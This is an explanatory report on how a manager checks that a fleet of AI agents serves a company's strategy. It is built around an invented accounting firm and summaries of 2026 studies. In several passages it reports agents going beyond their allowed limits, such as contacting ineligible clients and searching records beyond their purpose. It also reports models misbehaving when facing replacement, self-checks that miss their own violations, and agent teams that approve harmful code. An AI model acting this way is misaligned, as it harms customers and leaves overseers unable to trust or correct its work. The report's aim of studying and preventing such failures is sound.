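# Checking whether the combined work of many AI agents serves a manager's strategy

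## What a manager of many agents has to check

A manager of many AI agents has to check whether their combined work advances the organisation's strategy. Inspecting the agents one at a time is not enough, because each piece of work can be acceptable while the total runs against the strategy. A sales team, for example, can follow the rules on every deal and still sell to the wrong customers. Heads of large departments have long faced this problem, but with agents it arises faster and across more work, and some of the methods managers use with people do not work on agents.

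An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans, acts, observes the result and continues without a person directing each step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) exclude models that only answer a prompt, because they don't run in such a loop. They add that words such as "plans" describe patterns of output and don't imply human-like understanding. A fleet is all the agents whose work one manager is responsible for. It may include manager agents, which divide work among other agents and check what they return. Coding tools already do this when one agent starts several others to work on parts of a programming job. "Manager" on its own means a person.

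The problem is easiest to handle when one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. When agents deal with other companies' agents, or with unknown ones on the open internet, the manager faces conflicting interests and cannot inspect those outside agents. Such settings need shared rules between organisations and are outside the scope of this report.

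Some fleets are already very large. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed, among other things, regular reports on how well the company oversees its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that software screens each action individually before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate monitor reviews the record afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. According to Mint, it passes about 50 cases a week to people. All these figures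 are Anthropic's own.

An AI laboratory is hardly a typical user of agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Use is still patchy inside firms, with no more than 12% of all respondents reporting that their organisation was scaling agents in any given function. These figures are shares of respondents, so a respondent whose firm has twenty agents counts the same as one whose firm has twenty thousand.

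### Three questions about the same work

The example throughout is an invented company that sells accounting software. One manager is responsible for its 200 agents. Of these, 120 handle 6,000 customer support cases a day, or 50 each. Another 40 handle renewals, quoting prices each year on contracts worth $50 million at list price. Thirty write code and ten do marketing. The company's strategic intent (what it wants to achieve, why, and what it will give up or refuse to do for it) has three parts: keep the mid-sized customers, hold the average renewal discount at 10%, and build no features for single customers.

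The manager needs to know three things. Did each agent do its task? Do the pieces fit together? Does the whole serve the strategy?

Suppose renewals agents may offer 15% off when a customer's record contains a complaint, and 5% off otherwise. Support agents log every complaint, as their instructions require. Over a year, customers with at least one complaint on record account for $40 million of contracts, and the renewals agents quote them all 15% off. They quote 5% off on the other $10 million. The discounts total $6.5 million, which is 13% of the list price. A 10% average discount would have totaled $5 million.

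A reviewer who checks any one of these quotes finds a real complaint and a permitted discount, so each agent did its task. Following a complaint from the support conversation to the customer's record, the quote and the invoice shows that every handoff (the passing of work or information from one agent to another) was accurate, so the agents' work also fits together. But the company's discounts still total $1.5 million a year more than it intended, because two sensible instructions, to log every complaint and to concede something to an unhappy customer, combined to make the highest discount the usual one.

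The coding agents also fail to follow the strategy, but for a different reason. Support agents turn customers' requests into tickets with general wording, such as "add an export format" or "add an approval step". In a year the coding agents complete 300 of these tickets. Every change passes its tests and merges cleanly, yet 45 of the new features are each used by only one customer. No ticket named the customer who made the request, so a coding agent could not tell that it was building something the company had decided not to build. Constraints often get lost this way when work is split. The company also wants to keep its mid-sized customers, and this year's renewals only partly show whether it is succeeding. A customer who accepted the quote may have stayed for the service or only for the discount, and the manager will not learn which until the new contract ends.

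The answers can also differ the other way. If a handful of quotes broke the 15% limit but the average was 9.8%, some agents would have failed at their task. The manager would want to correct those agents but would have no reason to rethink the discount policy.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same separation more generally. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which differs from the ability to constrain a machine. Among other conditions, control requires that the goals of the parts agree with the higher goal (vertical alignment) and that the goals of overlapping parts agree with each other (horizontal alignment). In the accounting company, the support and renewals agents work smoothly together, but their combined work departs from the higher goal. By this definition, the manager can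 keep every agent within its limits and still not be in control of the discount.

A manager therefore can't tell whether the combined work serves the strategy by checking each agent separately. Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems of interacting agents. They argue that failures in these systems can't be divided among individual agents, so the system as a whole has to be governed. Their argument depends on interaction, but the accounting company shows that the problem can arise without it. If there were no complaint log and the forty renewals agents decided independently, without exchanging messages, their decisions would still produce an average discount that could be wrong.

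In most fleets today, agents interact little. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry in mid-2026, report that organisations rarely connect agents by design. When one agent passes a customer to another, it usually hands over the entire context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Such a fleet will have few cases where one agent's work doesn't fit with another's, but its aggregate output, the combined effect of all its work, needs checking just as much as that of a fleet whose agents interact more.

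### What the manager cannot see

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for cases where a principal delegates work to an agent, usually a person, who knows things the principal does not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to AI and separates two forms of the problem. Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking the job, as when an employer cannot tell whether an employee is working or idle. Hidden information means that the agent knows something beforehand that the principal cannot check, as when the seller of a used car knows its defects. The agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the actual outcome, which for the accounting company's renewals includes the $1.5 million.

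A good deal of this carries over to a fleet. Rauba and colleagues point to three things that a supervisor of AI agents does not see:

- Everything in an agent's context window, the limited stretch of text on which the model bases its next step. The renewals manager sees a quote. The agent had the complaint, the customer's emails and its own instructions in front of it.
- The agent's policy, the rule by which it turns that text into an action. It lies in the model's numerical parameters, which people can read out but cannot readily interpret.
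- The reasoning that led to the action. When an agent explains a decision, it typically composes the explanation afterwards.

A company can at least recover much of the context, because it can store every message and every use of a tool, which no employer can do with a salesperson's thoughts. But Rauba and colleagues observe that obtaining the record does not verify it, and that verifying it takes a lot of work. At 6,000 support cases a day, no manager can read more than a small fraction of the record.

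LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even when a principal and an agent have identical incentives, unequal information can lead the agent to act in a way the principal does not want. The renewals agents are an example. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they wanted higher discounts, but each saw only one customer's record, and none saw the running average.

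A manager agent is an agent to the human manager and a principal to the agents below it. It sees their reports but not all of the context that produced them. If it then summarises those reports for the human manager, the human lacks both the context missing from the reports and whatever the summary leaves out.

The economists' favourite remedy, changing what the agent earns, does not carry over to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three, and without a find the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage, which the owner sets at zero in this deliberately simple example, the miner shirks and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only on a find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, so the owner no longer needs to see it. The owner's expected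 profit rises to $1,500 less the expected bonus of about $67, or roughly $1,433.

An AI agent has no wage or career, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter it either. If the manager's instructions say that a bonus depends on the average discount, that statement affects the agent only as text in its context, if at all. The manager also loses some informal correction. Among forty salespeople, a few would be reluctant to give discounts, and eventually someone would mention at lunch that everyone was giving 15% off. Forty agents running from one specification are likely to interpret the rule the same way, so a flaw in it repeats across all of them.

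Researchers disagree about how much of the economics applies to AI agents. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no values of its own, only objectives that people program, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. "Program" is imprecise for a language model, whose tendencies come largely from the developer's training, with the manager adding instructions, tools and limits. Rauba and colleagues argue that models can acquire goals that nobody gave them. They cite experiments in simulated settings in which models misbehaved on learning that they faced replacement, and they conclude that designers should shape agents' incentives much as an employer would. The possibility of acquired goals deserves attention where an agent has a reason to conceal something, but it is a poor first explanation for a bad combined result. The accounting company overshot its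 discount even though its agents followed their instructions, so the remedies there are better instructions and a view of the total.

### Watching the work or measuring the result

If pay is unavailable, the manager can only watch what agents do and measure what they produce. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), by the management scholar William Ouchi, sets out when each of these can work. To control behaviour, the manager must know which actions lead to the desired result, since otherwise the manager can't tell what to watch for. To control output, the manager needs a reliable measure of the result but doesn't need to know how the work gets done. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four situations.

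| Does the manager know which actions lead to the result? | Can the manager measure the result? | Suitable control | Ouchi's example | Agent work of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Behaviour or output | The Apollo moon programme | Issuing an invoice from an agreed quote |
| Yes | No | Behaviour | A tin-can plant | Support that follows a written procedure |
| No | Yes | Output | A women's boutique | Code with good tests |
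| No | No | Shared values ("clan" control) | A research laboratory | Strategy advice |

Code is the clearest case for output control. Nobody can state the steps a model takes to write a good program, but a test suite can show whether the program works. Reid and colleagues regard software as an exception because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. However, the tests only establish that a feature does what the ticket asked for, and the accounting company's 45 single-customer features passed all of them.

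Customer relations belong in more than one part of the table. For a question about a tax code, the company knows the right procedure: identify the customer, find the current rule, answer from it, and pass the case to a person if no source covers it. A reviewer can check a transcript against those steps. The company is far less certain which steps make a customer stay for another year, and it sees the result only months later, after many other causes have affected it. So behaviour control can secure correct and courteous answers, but the relationship itself belongs closer to the bottom row.

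The same work can also move to a different row when the manager looks at the whole fleet instead of one agent. Nobody can tell from one quote whether the discount policy is holding, but anyone can tell from all the quotes with a single division. Features for single customers are just as easy to count once someone records who uses each feature. The accounting company's two known failures were therefore measurable across the fleet, but nobody was measuring at that level.

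Neither kind of check works for strategy advice. If the manager asks an agent whether the company should leave the small-business market, there is no known procedure for finding the right answer, and no result to measure until years after the decision. Even then, nobody will see how the alternative would have turned out. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in long-range planning, where no ground truth exists to check a plan against and early errors compound through the later steps. They also count law among the hard cases, although a qualified practitioner can at least assess legal work.

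Ouchi's answer for such work was the clan. The organisation selects people carefully, teaches them its values over a long period, and maintains those values through ritual and ceremony, so that members judge as the organisation would when nobody can check them. Only part of this applies to agents. A manager can choose the model and write down what the organisation wants and what it refuses to do. But an agent that exists for only one task can't absorb a culture over years, and it has no standing among colleagues to protect. The written statement has to take the place of long membership, and a person who has that membership should decide what to do with the agents' advice.

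## Stating the strategy so that agents can act on it and be checked against it

Most strategies are given to the people who carry them out in a sentence or two. At the accounting company, the strategy might be "Look after our customers, stay competitive on price and keep the product focused." A long-serving employee knows from experience how to apply that, but an agent has only the text. A 15% discount for a customer who has complained looks after the customer and keeps the price competitive, so the strategy as written permits the practice that cost the company $1.5 million.

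One test of a strategy statement is whether a sensible company might choose the opposite. No company sets out to neglect its customers, so "look after our customers" rules nothing out. Many software companies build features for single customers and charge well for them, so deciding not to do this changes what an agent should do.

### Writing the statement

Armies have long had to write instructions for people the writer cannot supervise. In 1982 the US Army added "commander's intent" to its doctrine, following a nineteenth-century German practice. Along with the plan, the commander briefly tells subordinates the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end, so that they can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes intent as the goals and the reason for pursuing them.

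Agents also need to know which goal gives way when two conflict, because such conflicts come up far more often than a manager can settle them. The manager can write the statement in this order:

1. Give the purpose and the reason for each part of it. In an unforeseen case, an agent has little else to reason from.
2. Describe the end state, meaning what should be true and by what date.
3. Rank the goals.
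4. List the limits that hold in every case. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes a transient goal, such as driving to a destination, from an invariant goal, such as never colliding with anything on the way. A limit is an invariant goal, and success elsewhere doesn't make up for breaking it.
5. Name the cases that an agent must refer to a person.

For the accounting company, the result might read:

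> We rely on mid-sized customers (20 to 250 employees) because they stay for years and need little special work. We keep discounts low because this year's discounted price becomes next year's starting price. We don't build features for single customers because we would have to maintain each one for years. By 31 December, at least 92% of the mid-sized customers whose contracts end this year will have renewed, discounts on the year's renewals will average 10% of list price, and every new feature will serve at least three customers. When these goals conflict, the 10% average comes before any single renewal. Within that average, mid-sized customers come before other customers. Renewals come before new sales. Never offer more than 15% off or promise a feature or future price. Always answer a complaint by having support fix the problem, not by cutting the price. Refer to the manager any mid-sized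 customer who will leave unless offered more than 15% off, any feature that the law requires but fewer than three customers need, and any case where following an instruction would defeat its purpose.

The ranking matters most for discounts. A customer with a $20,000 contract who gets 25% off still pays $15,000, while one who leaves pays nothing, so an agent that decides case by case will grant the discount nearly every time. The cost is visible only in next year's negotiations and in the total, where each extra percentage point on the average discount loses $500,000 a year. With the 10% average ranked first, the agents can give away $5 million on $50 million of contracts. If mid-sized customers hold $30 million of those contracts and get 12% off on average, they use $3.6 million, which leaves $1.4 million, or an average of 7% off, for everyone else.

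*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal, would store an intent in separate fields that software can read, including the goal, the constraints, the success criteria, the time limits and the authority behind the request. The authority field is worth adding to any statement of strategy because it lets an agent tell the company's policy from a customer's demand, however firmly worded.

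Every agent should receive the whole strategy statement, since constraints easily drop out when someone splits the work. The manager then writes down what would be true if the fleet were following the strategy. Turning these consequences into regular measures takes more work, but someone must at least be able to tell from the company's records if the fleet is violating the strategy.

| Consequence of the statement | How to check it |
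|---|---|
| Discounts for the year come to about $5 million | Add up the discounts to date; when half the contracts have renewed, the total should be near $2.5 million |
| A complaint alone earns no discount | Compare the average discount of mid-sized customers with and without a complaint on record; the two should be close |
| Mid-sized customers get the larger concessions | Compare their average discount with that of other customers |
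| No feature serves a single customer | Require each coding ticket to name at least three customers who need the feature; the 45 single-customer features would have failed |
| No agent promises features or future prices | Search the support, renewals and marketing messages for promises |
| Threats to leave over price reach the manager | List the mid-sized customers who left after asking for more than 15% off; each should have a referral on file |

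### How well people act on a stated intent

Shattuck and Woods tested whether officers acted as their superior intended when events departed from the plan. Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs each wrote an operation order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders under each battalion commander then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to him. An investigator then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could not carry out its assigned mission, but the battalion could still achieve its larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander described how he expected the company commanders to respond, and each company commander thought aloud on video while deciding.

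The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the company commanders' 32 decisions (53%) matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and matched only by coincidence. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34%) matched.

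The successful officers first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies. Those who failed generally didn't mention the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby endangered the larger objective.

The sample of sixteen company commanders is small. Each battalion commander's own answer was the standard, so some mismatches may reflect an unclear statement or a debatable preference. Still, all sixteen had briefed their plans back beforehand. This backbrief showed how they would carry out the plan, but not what they would do when it failed.

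### A backbrief from agents

A manager who wants a backbrief from agents should therefore ask about awkward cases as well as the plan. The manager should write down the expected answers before asking, as the battalion commanders did, because it is easy to accept a plausible answer once it has been given.

Suppose the manager writes twelve cases for the renewals agents. In one, a mid-sized customer with two complaints on record rejects a 12% discount and demands 15%, citing only the complaints. The manager expects the agent to hold at 12% and ask support to fix the problems. In another, a customer had 240 employees when it signed and has 300 now. For each case, the agent has to state what it would do, which goal that serves, what it would give up and whether it would refer the case. The manager can test a single agent because all forty run from one specification. But the same model can respond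 differently to the same prompt, so the manager should run each case several times. Five runs per case would give 60 answers to check.

If 51 match and five of the nine mismatches come from the customer that has grown, the statement is probably the cause, since it doesn't specify which date's headcount to use. The manager can fix that with a few words. The other four mismatches are scattered across the cases, and rewording may not fix them. Next, the agents draft quotes for the same cases in a test copy of the renewals system, and the manager compares them with the expected quotes.

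The test quotes are necessary because a model can describe its constraints correctly and still break them. Kruthof's *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested seven models on 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. When separate prompts asked for the original brief, the models restated it with about 97% accuracy. Yet many final proposals departed from at least one constraint the model had just restated. By one judge model's scoring, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's, and a second judge model's rates were higher for every model.

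Most of these departures were mild. The first judge rated 91% of the affected runs as stretching a constraint rather than anything worse. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the pressured runs they checked, compared with 7.7% of those where the model had answered a single request. The five commercial models' closing checklists flagged none of their 282 departures. Making a model reflect on the brief partway through lowered the departure rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. A manager should therefore test whether such reminders work on the model in use before relying on them.

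Users complain of similar behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies reports of failed delegation. Of these, 13.0% describe an agent violating an explicit instruction, and 11.5% describe it departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail.

### What a stated purpose prevents

A written statement still makes a large difference. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a 38-person asset management firm in Hong Kong with 415 invented contact records, and gave an agent the job of sending clients a quarterly update. One version of the agent's instructions included a single sentence limiting the job to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. The other version described the agent only as helping with client communications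 and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained repeatedly that the updates had reached too few people, but never authorised the agent to contact anyone new.

When the limits were unstated and the manager complained six times, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In one run it reached 220 people, although only 14 were eligible. When the limits were stated, it breached them in two of 15 runs after three complaints and in four of 15 after six. The paper's abstract gives the figure of two for six complaints, but the correct figure for comparison with the 13 is four. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but 15 runs are too few to show whether six complaints do more harm than three.

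In all 15 runs under sustained pressure, the agent also searched the records more widely than its stated purpose allowed, though it usually did not contact the extra people it found. A reviewer who read only the sent emails would have missed these searches. They would probably have missed the actual breaches too, because the emails were well written and correct but went to the wrong people. A reviewer can find this fault only by comparing the recipients with a written statement of who should receive the emails.

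Which limit the agent dropped depended on the firm's records, and apparently not on the limits' legal importance. It ignored the investor category when doing so enlarged the list from 14 people to 94. When ignoring the category would have added only a few names, it ignored consent instead in all fifteen runs, although marketing without consent can carry a prison sentence in Hong Kong.

Voroshilov then gave the agent a fixed purpose in every turn, a restricted search tool, a log and a check before each email, and there were no breaches in 15 runs. The study covers one task and tests one model almost exclusively. Voroshilov also scored the breaches alone and sells advice on AI governance, though the data and code are public.

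### Detailed rules or a stated purpose

The case for detailed rules is that they make agents predictable and their work easy to check. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper on military agents, gives another reason to distrust looser instructions. An agent built on a language model splits a goal into sub-goals and reorders them as circumstances change, and in doing so reinterprets the commander's intent.

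The argument against relying on detailed rules is that nobody can foresee everything they would have to cover. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct route to a solution differed from the prescribed one in 78% of cases. They also describe studies of nuclear power plants in which some operators followed rules by rote after circumstances had changed, while others adapted without knowing enough to do it well. More rules make rote behaviour more likely, but stating only the purpose leaves more room for uninformed improvisation.

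Long lists of rules are also hard for models to follow. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of conversations with many constraints, the best of 14 models satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks that a program could verify, and the average across models was 25.1%. The models also failed many constraints taken one at a time, especially those about format, so the length of the list isn't the only cause. But a manager who adds a rule to the prompt for each new problem should expect agents to miss some of the rules.

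The accounting company should write rules for decisions that recur and that a program can check, such as the size of a discount. Stating the purpose helps an agent notice when a rule doesn't fit. Suppose a competitor closes down and its customers offer to switch if the company matches their old price, 15% below list. The statement allows discounts of up to 15%, and its 10% average covers only renewals, so a marketing agent could reasonably conclude that it may offer all of these new customers the full 15%. But the stated reason, that this year's discount becomes next year's starting price, weighs against doing so.

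No statement could list every case like this. Even when it does cover a case, someone may have to judge how its general words apply to a particular record. Voroshilov's sentence about consent was clear enough, but the firm's records included consents marked as verbal and awaiting confirmation, undated consents, and duplicate entries that contradicted each other. Even without pressure, about 10% of the recipients were people whose eligibility the firm could not have proved.

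When a rule doesn't fit, an agent's best response depends on whether it can ask. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that commanders must express their intent more clearly when units are more likely to lose contact with them. A unit that loses contact has to improvise, but an agent can nearly always stop and ask, so the company should prefer that wherever a mistake would be expensive. The manager's time limits how many questions agents can ask. If support agents referred 1% of their 6,000 daily cases, the manager would have 60 to settle, which would take five hours at five minutes each.

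Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, measured how much it helps when agents ask users questions. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, simulates users who word requests badly, change their minds without saying so and lose patience if asked too much. With the same underlying model, an agent that never asked completed 49.9% of retail service tasks, while one that asked simple questions completed 67.6%. In airline service, the figures were 46.6% and 55.3%. In web shopping, asking simple questions hardly helped (52.5% and 54.8%), and one elaborate questioning method did worse than never asking. The gains were largest where the agent's actions changed customers' records, as a renewals agent's do.

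Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of real use on an unnamed agent platform. Two judge models checked for signs that the request had not conveyed what the user wanted or that the user's aim had changed. Among the sessions on which both judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed such a mismatch. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores. The percentage excludes sessions on which the judges disagreed, so the rate across all sessions could be quite different. The finding still suggests that unclear or changing requests are a common problem in real use, not only in benchmarks.

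### Changing the strategy in mid-work

A manager must also be able to change the fleet's goals, which Chin and colleagues count as part of being in control. Old goals can persist after the instructions change because traces of them remain in the agents' conversations, notes and queues.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how much those traces interfere. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and database queries, and spreads each over a conversation in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. The final requirements are the same as in a version of the task given in one clear message. Eight models fully solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when given the single message, and between 18% and 26% after the heaviest revisions.

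On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation with revisions. The length of the conversation was not the main cause of the drop, since a control conversation of the same length but without revisions scored 0.734.

Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help either. In a separate test, two tools that compress the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, against 0.367 with no help, probably because a summary can keep both the old requirement and its replacement. It can also keep conclusions the model drew from the old requirement. When software maintained a list of current requirements and removed outdated ones along with the conclusions drawn from them, the score rose to 0.467. Other kinds of recap with the same computing budget did about as well, so the list itself may not explain the gain. Even when the researchers supplied the correct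 final requirements within the old conversation, the score reached only 0.549, compared with 0.778 for a fresh start. This gives managers a good reason to restart agents with the new statement instead of adding a correction to a running conversation.

The company's software should hold the current strategy statement, because a model may not keep track of it. *StateWise* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which still acted on certain withdrawn constraints in 11% of its turns after a change. Asking the model to list the current constraints before each answer made it follow them less well, and its lists almost never matched the true ones. Larger models may do better, but software can supply the correct text with almost no extra work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also proposes keeping the original intent and numbering each revision, so that nothing replaces the original unnoticed.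 A reviewer can then judge a quote from June by the strategy that applied at the time.

Suppose that on 1 July the accounting company lowers its target for the remaining $25 million of renewals from 10% to 7%. The allowance for discounts in the second half of the year falls from $2.5 million to $1.75 million. The manager first pauses the renewals queue so that agents don't work to different targets, then reviews everything that might still reflect the 10%.

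| Where the old target survives | Example | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The 10% average in the statement that all 40 renewals agents receive | Replaces the whole statement with a new numbered version |
| Open conversations | A negotiation in which an agent has already worked towards 13% | Starts a new conversation with the new statement, the facts about the customer and any offer already made |
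| Saved notes | "Usual offer to mid-sized customers: 12%" | Deletes the note |
| Queued tasks | Quotes that agents drafted in June but have not sent | Has the agents draft them again |
| Promises to customers | Quotes that customers already hold | Honours them and counts their cost towards the new total |

The saved note is the easiest to miss. It follows from the old target but doesn't mention that target, so a search for "10%" won't find the note. Mid-sized customers hold $15 million of the remaining contracts, so 12% off would cost $1.8 million, more than the entire new allowance.

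Discounts already promised also change what new quotes can offer. If customers hold quotes on $5 million of contracts at 10% off, those discounts will cost $500,000 when the customers accept. That leaves $1.25 million for the other $20 million of contracts, so the new quotes have to average 6.25% off instead of 7%. Before restarting the queue, the manager can rewrite the expected answers to the twelve backbrief cases, rerun the cases and look for any answer that would have been right in June.

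## Dividing the work without losing the strategy

Once the strategy statement exists, someone has to split it into sub-tasks for different agents, which is called decomposition. Rauba and colleagues describe delegated work as three steps. First, a principal (the manager or a manager agent) chooses and assigns the sub-tasks. Each agent then produces an output from its own limited context. Finally, the principal combines the outputs into one result. The strategy can get lost in the first step if a sub-task leaves something out, and the principal may not notice in the third because the outputs don't show what is missing.

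### How a strategy gets lost

The simplest way to lose part of a strategy is to leave a limit out of the instructions for an agent that needs it. Suppose the accounting company has 200 contracts to renew in October, each worth $20,000 at list price. A manager agent, which has the full strategy statement, splits the job into three sub-tasks: gather each customer's history, calculate the quote, and write the covering message. It copies the 15% limit into the pricing sub-task but leaves the ban on promising future prices out of the writing sub-task, which doesn't appear to involve pricing. Thirty of the messages then assure the customer that this year's price will hold next year. Every quote is within the limit, but at an average discount of 10%, those 30 promises commit the company to $60,000 of discounts next year before any negotiation.

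Agents can also pursue sub-goals that conflict. The company gives its coding agents the goal of keeping maintenance costs low and its renewals agents the goal of keeping mid-sized customers. A coding agent removes an old format for importing bank statements because it costs $30,000 a year to maintain and has few users. Those users include 25 mid-sized customers whose contracts total $500,000 a year and are due for renewal that quarter. The renewals agents can offer them a discount but can't restore the format. Each agent served its own sub-goal, but none compared the $30,000 in savings with the $500,000 in contracts.

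Finally, some work may not be assigned to any agent. Under the company's strategy, support answers a complaint by getting the problem fixed. A support agent closes the case when it files a ticket, and a coding agent closes the ticket when the fix passes its tests. Neither agent is assigned to tell the customer about the fix. In one quarter, the coding agents fix 90 faults that mid-sized customers reported, but none of those customers is told. The company's records show 90 closed cases and 90 closed tickets, but the customers still think the product is broken when their contracts come up for renewal.

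### Comparing a team with a single agent

The best evidence on how dividing work affects limits comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They designed 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with a standard of conduct, and gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

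Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a bank asks how to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable borrowers are often lower-income households and minority communities who extend their loans or pay late fees. Agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and had to simulate the discussion itself, so that role-play alone would not explain a difference between its results and the group's.

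The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager agent divided a specification into tickets and coding agents worked on a shared codebase and approved one another's changes. One task was to build a system that recommends the 50 news articles likely to get the most views, from a collection where false articles tend to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

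Every result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. Seven language models graded the proposals. For business value they used a rubric for consulting competitions, and for ethics they used one adapted from Anthropic's constitution, the published document that describes how its Claude models should behave. The researchers scored the software by running it on new data and measuring views, the share of misinformation, the cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. The ethics score measures adherence to a specification, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that it determines what is ethical.

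On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, using a team raised the business score by 0.550 and lowered the ethics score by 0.483. A single agent given the bank's request refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed products that would improve customers' financial health. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and added a plan for documenting compliance. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

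On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics across the consultancy tasks. This is partly because they refused more often, and refusals received very high ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. They gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so people saw a smaller gap in the same direction. Each proposal had only one rater, who was recruited online and was not an ethicist, so the consistency of the ratings is unknown.

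The business scores had no such check. A proposal also loses points under their rubric if it switches to a more ethical problem than the one the client posed. Part of the teams' business advantage in the consultancy therefore comes from how the researchers defined success, a weakness the software scores don't have.

### Why the teams dropped the limits

The researchers read the transcripts and found two main causes. The first was decomposition, or splitting the work into narrow jobs. Consultancy agents that considered the whole problem sometimes raised ethical concerns, while agents given only one part, such as financial projections or web searches, just did the job.

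The second was that agents which recognised a problem failed to correct the others. Some colleagues ignored their emails about it. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and carried on without it. Agents also tended to accommodate a colleague's harmful suggestion by adding caveats, so the final proposal could contain both the suggestion and reassuring language. The bank's compliance plan came about this way, and a manager who read the proposal might take the plan as a sign that someone had dealt with the concern.

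One run of the news task shows how a limit can vanish even when the original instructions state it. The specification allowed no more than 5% misinformation among the 50 recommendations. The team's documentation kept the aim of reducing misinformation but gave the target as 20%. The ranking code then did the opposite of what the documentation described. It calculated each article's priority as

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

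and put the highest results first. An article with a misinformation score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 would get 0.87, while a reliable article with scores of 0.1 and 0.8 would get 0.31. As a result, 88% of the recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% in the single agent's version. The team's version also got 4.1 million views to the single agent's 2.7 million. Predicted views do not appear in the team's formula at all. False articles attracted more views in this test, so a coding error improved the business result. The single agent also missed the 5% limit, so keeping the job whole reduced the damage without preventing it.

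Review inside the team didn't catch such errors reliably. In one run, the agent responsible for the evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximised it. It asked for approval from a second agent, which had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the script without pointing out the inconsistency. Reviewing agents generally ran the existing tests and did not check whether the change conflicted with their own work.

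These explanations come from reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues did not test whether putting the missing limits back into the sub-tasks would close the gap, so the causes are plausible but unproven.

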